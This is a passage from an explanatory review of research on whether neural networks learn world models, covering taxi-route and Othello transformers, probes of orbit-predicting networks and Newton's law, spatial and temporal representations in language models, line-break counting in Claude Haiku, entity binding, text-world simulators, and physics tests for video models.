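|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid rides, detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid rides, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Each detour in the table replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. When one turn in ten was a detour, the two networks trained on shortest routes failed on nearly every ride.

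Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't fit the real streets. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate that the network made errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

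A similar contrast appeared in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and kept playing legally after forced detours. The network trained on championship games usually failed to match two openings that led to the same board, and it began making illegal moves as soon as it was forced into a detour.

### A good map and a lost driver

A driver with a perfect map can still take an impossible turn if she is wrong about where she is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the network trained on random routes, as well as the directions it produced. They argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the network made this kind of error.

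They found a direction in the activations for nearly every intersection. For 99.6 percent of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position at least 90 percent of the time. The researchers then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the direction for an intersection next to the destination. In 200 test scenes, the network chose the right move for the new position 93 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when they added the direction for a random intersection, so it was using its map to choose moves. It also had a good map of where moves lead, since a probe predicted the result of a given move correctly in 89 percent of cases, at intersections left out of the probe's training.

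The errors came from losing track of the taxi's position. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were rare in training. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions in the activations, so many of these mix-ups still lead to legal turns.

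Beckmann and colleagues also explain the poor compression score differently. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had placed the taxi at the correct shared intersection. Its tracking of the taxi's position failed later, during the continuation. When they kept adding the correct position to the activations, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success in a harsh version of the detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent. Many failures remained, so faulty tracking may not be the whole explanation. However, strengthening one signal is an imperfect repair, so faulty tracking may still have caused some of those failures.

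The same methods confirm the original conclusion for the other two networks. In the one trained on shortest routes, the directions reliably identified only 13 percent of intersections, and the probe predicted only 24 percent of moves correctly. The earlier probe's accuracy of over 90 percent was an average over rides, which busy intersections can dominate. Yet this network found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. It had an internal compass that pointed towards the destination, and Beckmann and colleagues could steer the taxi by changing it. The network predicted well with a very poor map, but this depended on training data that contained only the best routes and never showed what happens after a wrong turn.

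The training task also affects how well a model learns the underlying structure. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random routes for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary next-token prediction, compression was 0.65, and 85 percent of rides succeeded despite random detours at 75 percent of turns. They then added a second task, in which a small helper network predicts the main network's final activations at the next step from its current final activations and the next token. This rewards the main network for summarising the past in a form that can be updated one move at a time. Compression rose to 0.71, and the share of rides that succeeded despite the detours rose to 95 percent.

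Language models that learn to navigate can have the same weakness. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) tested one on 10,000 routes it had originally got right. After a random change of road, the model chose a valid next road only 12 percent of the time.

### Four routes and a coin toss

The taxi tests examine a network on the task it learned. People often want to adapt a trained network to something new, and a network that had learned the state of the world should then need only a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test around this idea, which they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes that read activations, it retrains the whole network:

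1. Choose the states that the network is supposed to have learned, such as board positions.
2. Toss a coin for each state, and label every input that leads to that state with the result.
3. Train a copy of the network on a small set of these labelled inputs.
4. Record its predictions for other inputs.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses and a fresh copy, usually 100 times.

The researchers don't mark single predictions right or wrong. They compare predictions for pairs of inputs. Let φ(x) be the true state for input x, and let m(x) be a retrained copy's prediction. The first measure is how well the network respects state,

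R = Pr( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ),

and the second is how well it distinguishes state,

D = 1 − Pr( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ),

where the probabilities are over pairs of inputs and all the retrained copies.

Suppose routes a and b lead to corner P, and routes c and d lead to corner Q. Two coins can land in four ways, and each row below shows the predictions of one retrained copy. The ideal learner bases its predictions on the corner each route leads to. The flawed learner treats route b like the routes to Q, perhaps because all three end with the same turn.

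| Labels for P and Q | Ideal: a, b, c, d | Flawed: a, b, c, d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

a shares a corner with b, and c shares one with d, so the four rows give eight comparisons. For the ideal learner, all eight match, so R = 1. For the flawed learner, a and b differ in the middle two rows, so R = 6/8 = 0.75.

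Four pairs have different corners, giving 16 comparisons. The ideal learner's predictions match in eight of them, because the two coins sometimes land the same way, so D = 1 − 8/16 = 0.5. The flawed learner's predictions match in 12, so D = 0.25. A learner that always answers 0 would have a perfect R but a D of zero, which is why the test uses both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On that scale, the flawed learner scores 0.5 on each.

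### Enough of the board

The simplest world they tested was a line of up to five positions. At each step, a marker moves left or right or stays put, and it can't move past either end. Every network learned to predict legal moves perfectly. With five positions, however, the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer's design may therefore be part of the problem, since it can look back at every earlier move and relies less on a summary.

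In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer that went through the same coin-toss exercise scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves hadn't helped.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. The score for distinguishing state supports this, since it was 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. When they retrained a network to report the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still gave a board with exactly the right legal moves. The network seemed to have recovered enough of the board for the task it was originally trained on.

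Another possible reason for the gap is that boards that allow the same moves look more alike, just as the three middle positions on the line are close together. A learner that knew every square but expected similar boards to have similar labels would also tend to confuse these boards. That expectation is usually sensible, but it fails for labels chosen by coin toss.

Results from less arbitrary tasks were much better. When the researchers retrained the networks to predict which colour had more discs on the board, a transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that hadn't. The first transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board, which fits the evidence from probes of Othello-GPT.

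### Five laws of gravity

The best-known experiment in the 2025 study concerns planets. Johannes Kepler worked out in the early 17th century that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned anything like Newton's law.

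Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token. The predictions were very accurate. Even 100 steps ahead, the average squared error was less than a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. In one version of their probe, the researchers used simple functions of this state as labels instead of coin tosses. The retrained networks often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical states.

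They then retrained the network to predict the force itself. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, and the predicted arrows elsewhere were badly wrong. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and gave the results to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a short formula that fits. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, including

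F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))  and  F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

None of them resembled Newton's law. As a control, the researchers used a simple method that was given the true state of each system and predicted the force from the two most similar labelled examples. The same program recovered the correct law from this method's predictions all five times.

A regression program always returns some formula, so these five mean that the network's predictions followed no simple law, not that it contained five laws of gravity. The control had an advantage because it was given the planet's mass. An orbit reveals very little about that mass, since m₁ cancels out of the planet's acceleration, F/m₁ = Gm₂/r². Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by scaling the force arrows within each orbit. For force strength, they supplied two true values from every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies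 with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other, but the regression still returned a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading language models in mid-2025, also made mostly poor predictions. Each received 450 positions and ten force values, but wasn't told that the values were forces.

### The instrument that changed the reading

Retraining changes the network, so it may destroy what the researchers are looking for. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared the retrained network with a linear probe on the original network, with its weights unchanged. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the retrained network's estimates. A linear probe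 on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the original network had done much of the computation needed to turn positions into forces.

They also found a likely cause of the damage. Every star in the retraining data had the same mass, so the network could fit those examples without using much of what it had learned. After retraining, its later layers had lost information about each planet's speed and distance from the star, but not about mass. Symbolic regression on the probe's estimates gave a formula with a 1/r² term, although the formula also contained other terms.

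Retraining can err in the other direction too. One network had failed to learn to predict a simulation of exploding stars, and a linear probe could recover almost no information about the gas's energy from its activations. After full retraining, the network's estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true energy, because the retraining itself had taught it to estimate the energy.

Internò and colleagues show that the orbit network contained a fair approximation of the force. This doesn't establish that the network would use the force when learning something new, which was the original question. A scientist adapting such a network would care about both, and could probably get better results by leaving most of its weights fixed.

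### Two positions or a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found other problems with how the network had learned. Each coordinate is divided into 7,000 bins, and each bin has its own token. The network has to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, because at the start of training their tokens are as unrelated as any two words. The best linear fit between the numbers that represent each token and the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. In this representation, points on a circular orbit formed four blurry clouds.

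Using more bins makes this harder. In small experiments on a point moving back and forth, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, because the force depends on distance. Internò's results suggest that this is too strong, since a later layer of such a network had recovered a good deal of the force.

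Vafa and colleagues had also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens, and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced this to compounding errors, which sometimes sent the predicted orbit into the sun. They added random noise to the positions during training so that the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted better than the best token-based network at every size of training set they tried.

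It still hadn't learned Newton's law very precisely. It could use up to 100 earlier positions, whereas Newton's law needs only two. If a is the planet's acceleration and Δt is the time between positions, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt².

The first two terms continue the last movement in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the star. In units where a planet circles its star at distance 1 and speed 1, the acceleration a also has size 1. With Δt = 0.2, suppose the last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line gives (1.020, 0.199). Gravity reduces the first coordinate by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, giving (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

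When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, linear probes could recover the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 when it was given 100. The features of the ellipse, such as its length and width, showed the opposite pattern, with an R² of about 0.998 for 100 positions and 0.9 for two. The network given two positions had learned a Newtonian model, based on forces, while the one given 100 had learned a Keplerian model, based on the shape of the orbit.

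The high score for force is less surprising than it looks, because the equation can be rearranged to give acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. Two of these are the network's inputs and the third is its output, so any network that accurately predicts the third from the other two comes close to encoding the direction and size of the pull in each coordinate. But the probes could also recover the overall strength of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether changing the encoded force would change the predictions to match.

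### The better predictor

The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions than the one that encoded force, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. In the example above, the planet moves about 0.2 between positions. If each position is off by 0.01 along the orbit, away from the other, the planet seems to have moved 0.22, and its speed looks 10 percent too high. A planet that really had that speed would take about 42 percent longer to orbit the star. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions can average out most of the errors. If the errors are independent, the average is off by about a tenth as much as a single position.

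So a researcher who chose between these networks by how accurately they predict would pick the one with the less precise representation of force. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

The ellipse-fitter may still have a world model. For one planet and a fixed star, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel describe the same state as its position and velocity, and either description determines where the planet will go next. But the networks differ in how well they can handle change. If an asteroid hit the planet and altered its speed, the Newtonian network should be right again after seeing two positions from the new orbit, because it uses only two. The ellipse-fitter would still have up to 98 positions from the old orbit in its input at that point. Both would probably fail if there were a second star,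 because they learned from systems with one star of fixed mass. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to handle unfamiliar situations better, but they didn't test this.

All of these networks were transformers, so the transformer design doesn't prevent a network from representing force. But limiting the network to two positions gave it part of Newton's answer. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a similar point with an imaginary mechanical neural network from Kepler's time. One version fits smooth curves to the recorded positions of Mars in the sky. The other models the planets as moving around the Sun, but only because its inventor built in that assumption.

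In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction but gave the network other kinds of help. In one version, they also trained it to output the planet's angular momentum, which depends on mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant throughout an orbit. The extra task cut the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 over five training runs, even though the network did not output angular momentum when forecasting. Forecasts could therefore improve a lot without any change to the tokens.

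Learning the force was harder. The best version used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own activations for a planet would change from one moment to the next. After retraining on a few true forces, its arrows scored 0.54 for direction, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. A perfect score is 1, and an arrow 57 degrees off would score 0.54.

More accurate forecasts didn't always follow the laws of physics more closely, either. When Christou and colleagues added a component that computed the distances and relative motion between bodies, the average squared error fell from 0.20 to 0.06, but the predicted planets' angular momentum drifted further from its true, constant value.

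## What do language models represent about places, times and changing situations?

The taxi and orbit networks learned from lists of turns and positions. Language models learn mainly from text, which rarely gives coordinates, but what people write about a place often depends on where it is. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to recover a map from Llama 2, a family of open language models that Meta released that year.

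The researchers ran the names of places through the models and trained a linear probe to read each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. They did the same for dates, using the deaths of historical figures over 3,000 years, the release of songs, films and books since 1950, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. For each name, the error is the share of other names that the probe placed closer to the correct location or date than it placed the name itself, so guessing would give 50 percent. The last column gives the error for probes trained without any data from the country, state, borough, century, decade or year being tested.

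| Names | Number | R² | Error | Error, region or period left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 26.2% | 43.3% |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 18.2% | 20.0% |

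These results were almost the same when the prompt asked the model where the place was, so the model seems to represent a place's location just from reading its name. Some of this geographic information is already in the text. Earlier researchers had recovered rough positions for a few hundred well-known cities from simple statistics about which words occur together.

A probe could get a high R² even if the model had no map. Suppose Llama had only a feature for each country, such as "in Norway" or "in Kenya". The probe could learn a weight of 64 for the Norway feature and 0 for the Kenya feature, and place every Norwegian town at 64 degrees north. The fit would still be good, because latitude varies much more between countries than within most of them, but the probe would have learned the latitudes from its training data rather than from Llama.

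This is why Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. A probe trained without any Norwegian towns would not have learned the right weight for the Norway feature. The error rose only to 16.4 percent, and the probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model has its own coordinates, and that the probe had memorised how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that features for larger regions, such as "in Scandinavia", might produce the same result. In New York, the probes did little better than guessing on a borough left out of their training data.

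The model might also contain a map without using it. In the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron that tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held it at different values while the model completed sentences ending in "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed. The evidence that Llama uses its map of places is weaker. Silencing one neuron most harmed predictions such as "Europe" in a sentence about one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, but a feature meaning "in Europe" would explain that without any coordinates. Even a perfect map would rank low on Andreas's scale of models, because it represents where things are but not how anything changes.

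### Eight characters left

Claude Haiku 3.5 tracks a different kind of position, how far along it is in a line of text, and there is much better evidence that it uses the result. Old emails, court rulings and computer code often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line will break, a model needs a count of the characters already in the line, but tokens don't come labelled with their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Haiku keeps this count and uses it to predict line breaks.

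In the paper's main example, a line can hold 50 characters, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number had been 50, the next word would have been "tin" and the line would have reached only 46 characters.

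When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages followed a curve that twisted through six dimensions. A linear probe could still read the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high probe score alone doesn't establish that the model uses a straight scale. The curve keeps the counts apart while using few dimensions. On a straight scale, 150 counts would either crowd together or reach enormous values, and giving each count a separate direction would take 150 dimensions.

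Haiku has a similar curve for the width of the line, which it estimates from earlier lines, and the shape makes the two easy to compare. Suppose for simplicity that both curves are circles, so the current count i and the width k become the angles ωi and ωk. An attention head can turn one circle by s characters before comparing them. The strength of the match is then

cos ω(k − i − s),

which is highest when exactly s characters remain. If the model represented each count by a single number, the same operation would give a multiple of i × k, which has no peak near the end of the line. Haiku uses several heads with different values of s, because one of them alone would respond in much the same way to 5 remaining characters and to 17.

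Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the activations. When they deleted the six dimensions that hold the count, Haiku's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts, they could change whether Haiku broke the line before "aluminum".

They also used their account to design a kind of optical illusion. Two @ signs in a row often appear in listings of changes to computer code, where it can make sense to count from them instead of from the start of the line. The researchers put this pair into the aluminum text, where it had no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. Some of the counting heads attended to it anyway, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried disrupted the prediction less. So although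 Haiku's count is precise, it depends partly on cues that can mislead it in unfamiliar text.

Other researchers have found similar curves for colours, dates and the years of the twentieth century. Hues and dates are cyclic, so their curves should form closed loops, like the ring for the hours of a clock. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find Haiku's count using only probes and patching, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They found the curves only after using a dictionary of features to work out what to look for.

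### Who has the key

A character count is one number, but a story may contain several people and objects. Suppose a text says that Maria has the key and Tom has the map. A model that represented only these two people and two things couldn't distinguish this from a text in which Tom has the key. It also has to bind each person to the right object. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that the larger models in the Pythia and LLaMA families do this by adding a kind of tag to the activations:

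Maria: m + b₁  key: k + c₁

Tom: t + b₂  map: p + c₂

Here m, t, k and p represent the people and objects themselves. The tags b₁ and c₁ mark the members of one pair, and b₂ and c₂ mark the members of the other. Swapping b₁ and b₂ should make the model answer that Maria has the map, and such swaps did reverse the models' answers.

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used these tags to read whole statements from the activations of Tülu 2, a model with 13 billion weights built on Llama 2. A propositional probe first detects items such as names and occupations, then pairs the ones whose tags match. Given a text in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the probe recovers who has which job. They trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

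They stayed accurate in some cases where the model's answer was wrong, for example because someone had hidden a misleading instruction in the prompt or because the model relied on a stereotype about men's and women's jobs. In these cases, the model had apparently represented the situation correctly but failed to use that representation.

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied how language models represent facts that change during a text. They gave BART and T5, two early and fairly small language models, either instructions for emptying and mixing beakers or the transcript of a text adventure. Linear probes could partly recover the current state of each object from the models' activations. When the researchers inserted activations for a beaker that had just been emptied, the models became more likely to continue the text as though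 the beaker were empty.

### By way of Texas

Answering a question sometimes requires a fact that the text doesn't mention. When Claude Haiku 3.5 named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used Texas as an intermediate step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the attribution graph, in which "Dallas" activated features for Texas and "capital" activated features that favoured naming a capital city. Together, these features raised the probability of "Austin".

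Putting in features for California or Georgia made the model answer with that state's capital ("Atlanta" for Georgia), which shouldn't have happened if it had memorised Austin as the answer to this question. The second step evidently works on whichever state the first step supplies, so the model can combine two facts that it may never have seen together. But both facts are permanent, and combining them doesn't require the model to predict the result of an action.

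### A house made of text

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested that ability by having language models stand in for programs that simulate an environment. An agent types an action, such as opening a drawer, and the model has to write what happens next. Its reply counts as correct only if it exactly matches the real program's. The programs included a simulated house (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop).

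The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without further training. They also trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tens of thousands of recorded sessions. The last column of the table shows consistency, measured on whole tasks. An agent attempted a task inside the trained model's simulation, and the researchers then repeated its actions in the real program. Consistency is the success rate of these repeated actions divided by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real program.

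| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Consistency over whole tasks (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Laboratory | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventures | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

If errors were independent, the trained Qwen would get 20 replies in a row exactly right about 97 percent of the time in the house, but only about 1 percent of the time in the shop. Consistency in the shop is much higher than that because many errors are harmless, such as a wrong detail about a product the agent never considers buying.

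The consistency score can also make a simulation look more accurate than it is, because it compares only overall success rates. In the house, an agent using GPT-4o-mini succeeded at fewer than 8 percent of the tasks in the real program. It had the same success rate when its simulated actions were repeated there, so its consistency score was a perfect 1.00. We can't tell much from that score about whether the simulation was right during the tasks the agent failed.

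The good results also depended on the information the simulator was given. For the house and the laboratory, Li and colleagues gave it a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. In the shop, the simulator had to invent search results. When the researchers supplied real ones at the start, consistency for an agent using GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

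The simulator also needed training on varied behaviour. One version was trained only on GPT-4o's sessions in the laboratory, and its consistency was 0.49 when the weaker GPT-4o-mini used it, probably because GPT-4o-mini took actions that GPT-4o never took. Replacing some of those sessions with sessions from three other models, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised the score to 0.81. In the house, the trained models worked well in new layouts and even new types of room, so they hadn't just memorised the rooms.

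Such a simulator can help an agent avoid mistakes. In the shop, paying ends the task, so the researchers let agents simulate the purchase first. With up to ten of these checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29 to 35 percent. But training on records of actions and their results made Qwen a purpose-built world model. The study therefore shows that a language model can become a good simulator of a small world. The scores without this training are better evidence of what a model had already learned from text.

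### The same maze, written twice

A model with an internal map of a maze should be able to use it however the maze is described. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. Each maze was described either as a list of connections, such as "(0,0) joins (0,1)", or as a grid of characters in which # stood for a wall. The table shows how often the models found the right route when prompted to reason step by step. Each figure comes from 50 mazes.

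| | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, grid | 7 × 7, list | 7 × 7, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% |

Without the instruction to reason, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the 5 × 5 mazes in either form. It most often failed by heading straight for the exit through the walls.

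Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods that depend on how the maze is written down. That fits the results for three of the four models, but the comparison has weaknesses. The mazes contained loops and often had several possible routes, yet a route counted as correct only if it matched the stored solution exactly. The grid may also be harder to read than the list. In a list, a wall is a missing connection between two neighbouring cells. In the grid, walls fill whole squares, so drawing an arbitrary 5 × 5 maze can take 9 × 9 squares. A model might therefore fail before it has built any map, and the researchers note that they didn't look inside the models to check.

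Another test consisted of four consecutive questions about distances in one maze, with the last identical to the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini recalculated the repeated answer from scratch, while Claude gave a shorter answer and sometimes referred to its earlier analysis. Recalculating is weak evidence that a model has no lasting map, since it is also a reasonable way to avoid repeating a mistake. But most of the models also showed little sign of reusing their results when a later question only overlapped with earlier ones.

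### Counting pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, borrowed a test from research on how people reason about machines. A pulley system with a mechanical advantage of 4 lets someone lift a weight with a quarter of the force, but they must pull the rope four times as far as the weight rises. The advantage depends on how the rope runs through the system, and a pulley that only changes the rope's direction doesn't increase it. Robertson and Wolff gave GPT-4, GPT-4 Vision, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus the computer code for drawings of such systems, but not the drawings.

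When the mechanical advantage could be anything from 1 to 5, the models got it right 23 to 26 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They mostly ignored irrelevant details, such as the thickness of the rope, and gave higher answers for systems with more pulleys, which is a sensible heuristic because those systems usually do have a greater advantage. After Robertson and Wolff controlled for the number of pulleys and other features, only GPT-4o still gave higher answers when the true advantage was greater.

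In the next experiment, the models had to choose between a working system and a random jumble of the same parts. They chose the working one 81 percent of the time on average, ranging from 71 percent for GPT-4o to 92 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Both drawings had the same number of pulleys, so counting can't explain this result, but the models' explanations often relied on it. In one pair, GPT-4 picked the working system and gave as its reason that this system had more pulleys.

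Robertson and Wolff then replaced the jumble with a system that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o chose correctly 55 percent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 46 percent, so they had probably recognised the jumble by its disorder rather than by following the force along the rope. The question didn't mention that one system was broken, which may have led the models to assume that both worked. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

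### How many mugs aren't steaming?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including recent ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variations.

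The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variation in a family, their average fell to 86 percent. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4 percent. Some drop is unavoidable, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time would give four independent correct answers in a row only 89 percent of the time. With several tries, the top five could solve every family, so they seem to have the necessary abilities but not to use them reliably.

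The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five slightly older models got it wrong. Those models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Only six of the 136 families are about everyday physics or cause and effect, and no question requires a model to track a situation over several turns.

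Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. If a model has misidentified which mugs are steaming, more reasoning about the count won't correct that error.

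## Do video models represent physics?

A video model such as Meta's V-JEPA only makes predictions, so researchers can't question it as they would a chatbot. To find out whether its predictions reflect any physics, they borrowed a test from developmental psychology called violation of expectation. A psychologist shows an infant two nearly identical scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measures how long the infant looks at each. A longer look at the impossible scene suggests that the infant expected something else. Infants may also look longer at a scene because they prefer it, so psychologists usually get them used to similar scenes first.

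Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted the test for V-JEPA, the predecessor of the V-JEPA 2 model that has controlled robot arms. Prediction error takes the place of looking time. The "surprise" at time t is the distance between the encoding that V-JEPA predicts for the next frames and the encoding of what really came next:

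Sₜ = ‖F(E(past)) − E′(future)‖₁,

where E is the encoder, F is the predictor and E′ is the slowly changing copy of the encoder that supplies the targets in training.

### A ball behind a screen

Suppose two videos show a ball rolling behind a screen. In one it comes out on the right, and in the other it never comes out. Suppose also that one number in the encoding is 1 when a ball is visible to the right of the screen and 0 when it isn't. A model that keeps track of the hidden ball might predict 0.8 when the ball is due to appear. Its error would be 0.2 for the possible video and 0.8 for the impossible one. A model that stops tracking the ball once it is hidden might predict 0.1. Its errors would be 0.9 and 0.1, so its surprise would be higher for the possible video.

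Real differences are much smaller. In scenes that tested object permanence, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.56, and the impossible event raised it by only 0.008. Surprise varied more than that among physically possible videos, because some scenes are harder to predict. Garrido and colleagues therefore compared pairs of videos that were identical except for the impossible event.

V-JEPA's surprise was higher for the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple computer animations. The model did less well on GRASP, another animated set (66 percent), and on InfLevel, which uses real videos (62 percent). Guessing would give 50 percent. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still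 scored above 70 percent on every property in IntPhys.

Garrido and colleagues concluded that predicting in a learned representation space is enough to acquire an understanding of intuitive physics. Their comparison doesn't show that this kind of prediction is necessary, because VideoMAEv2 had different training data and the language models took a different test. They had to name the impossible video in each pair, and Gemini lost 10 to 15 percent of the pairs by refusing to choose. In a later study, Cosmos, which predicts in the compressed space of an autoencoder, scored 85 percent on the IntPhys test.

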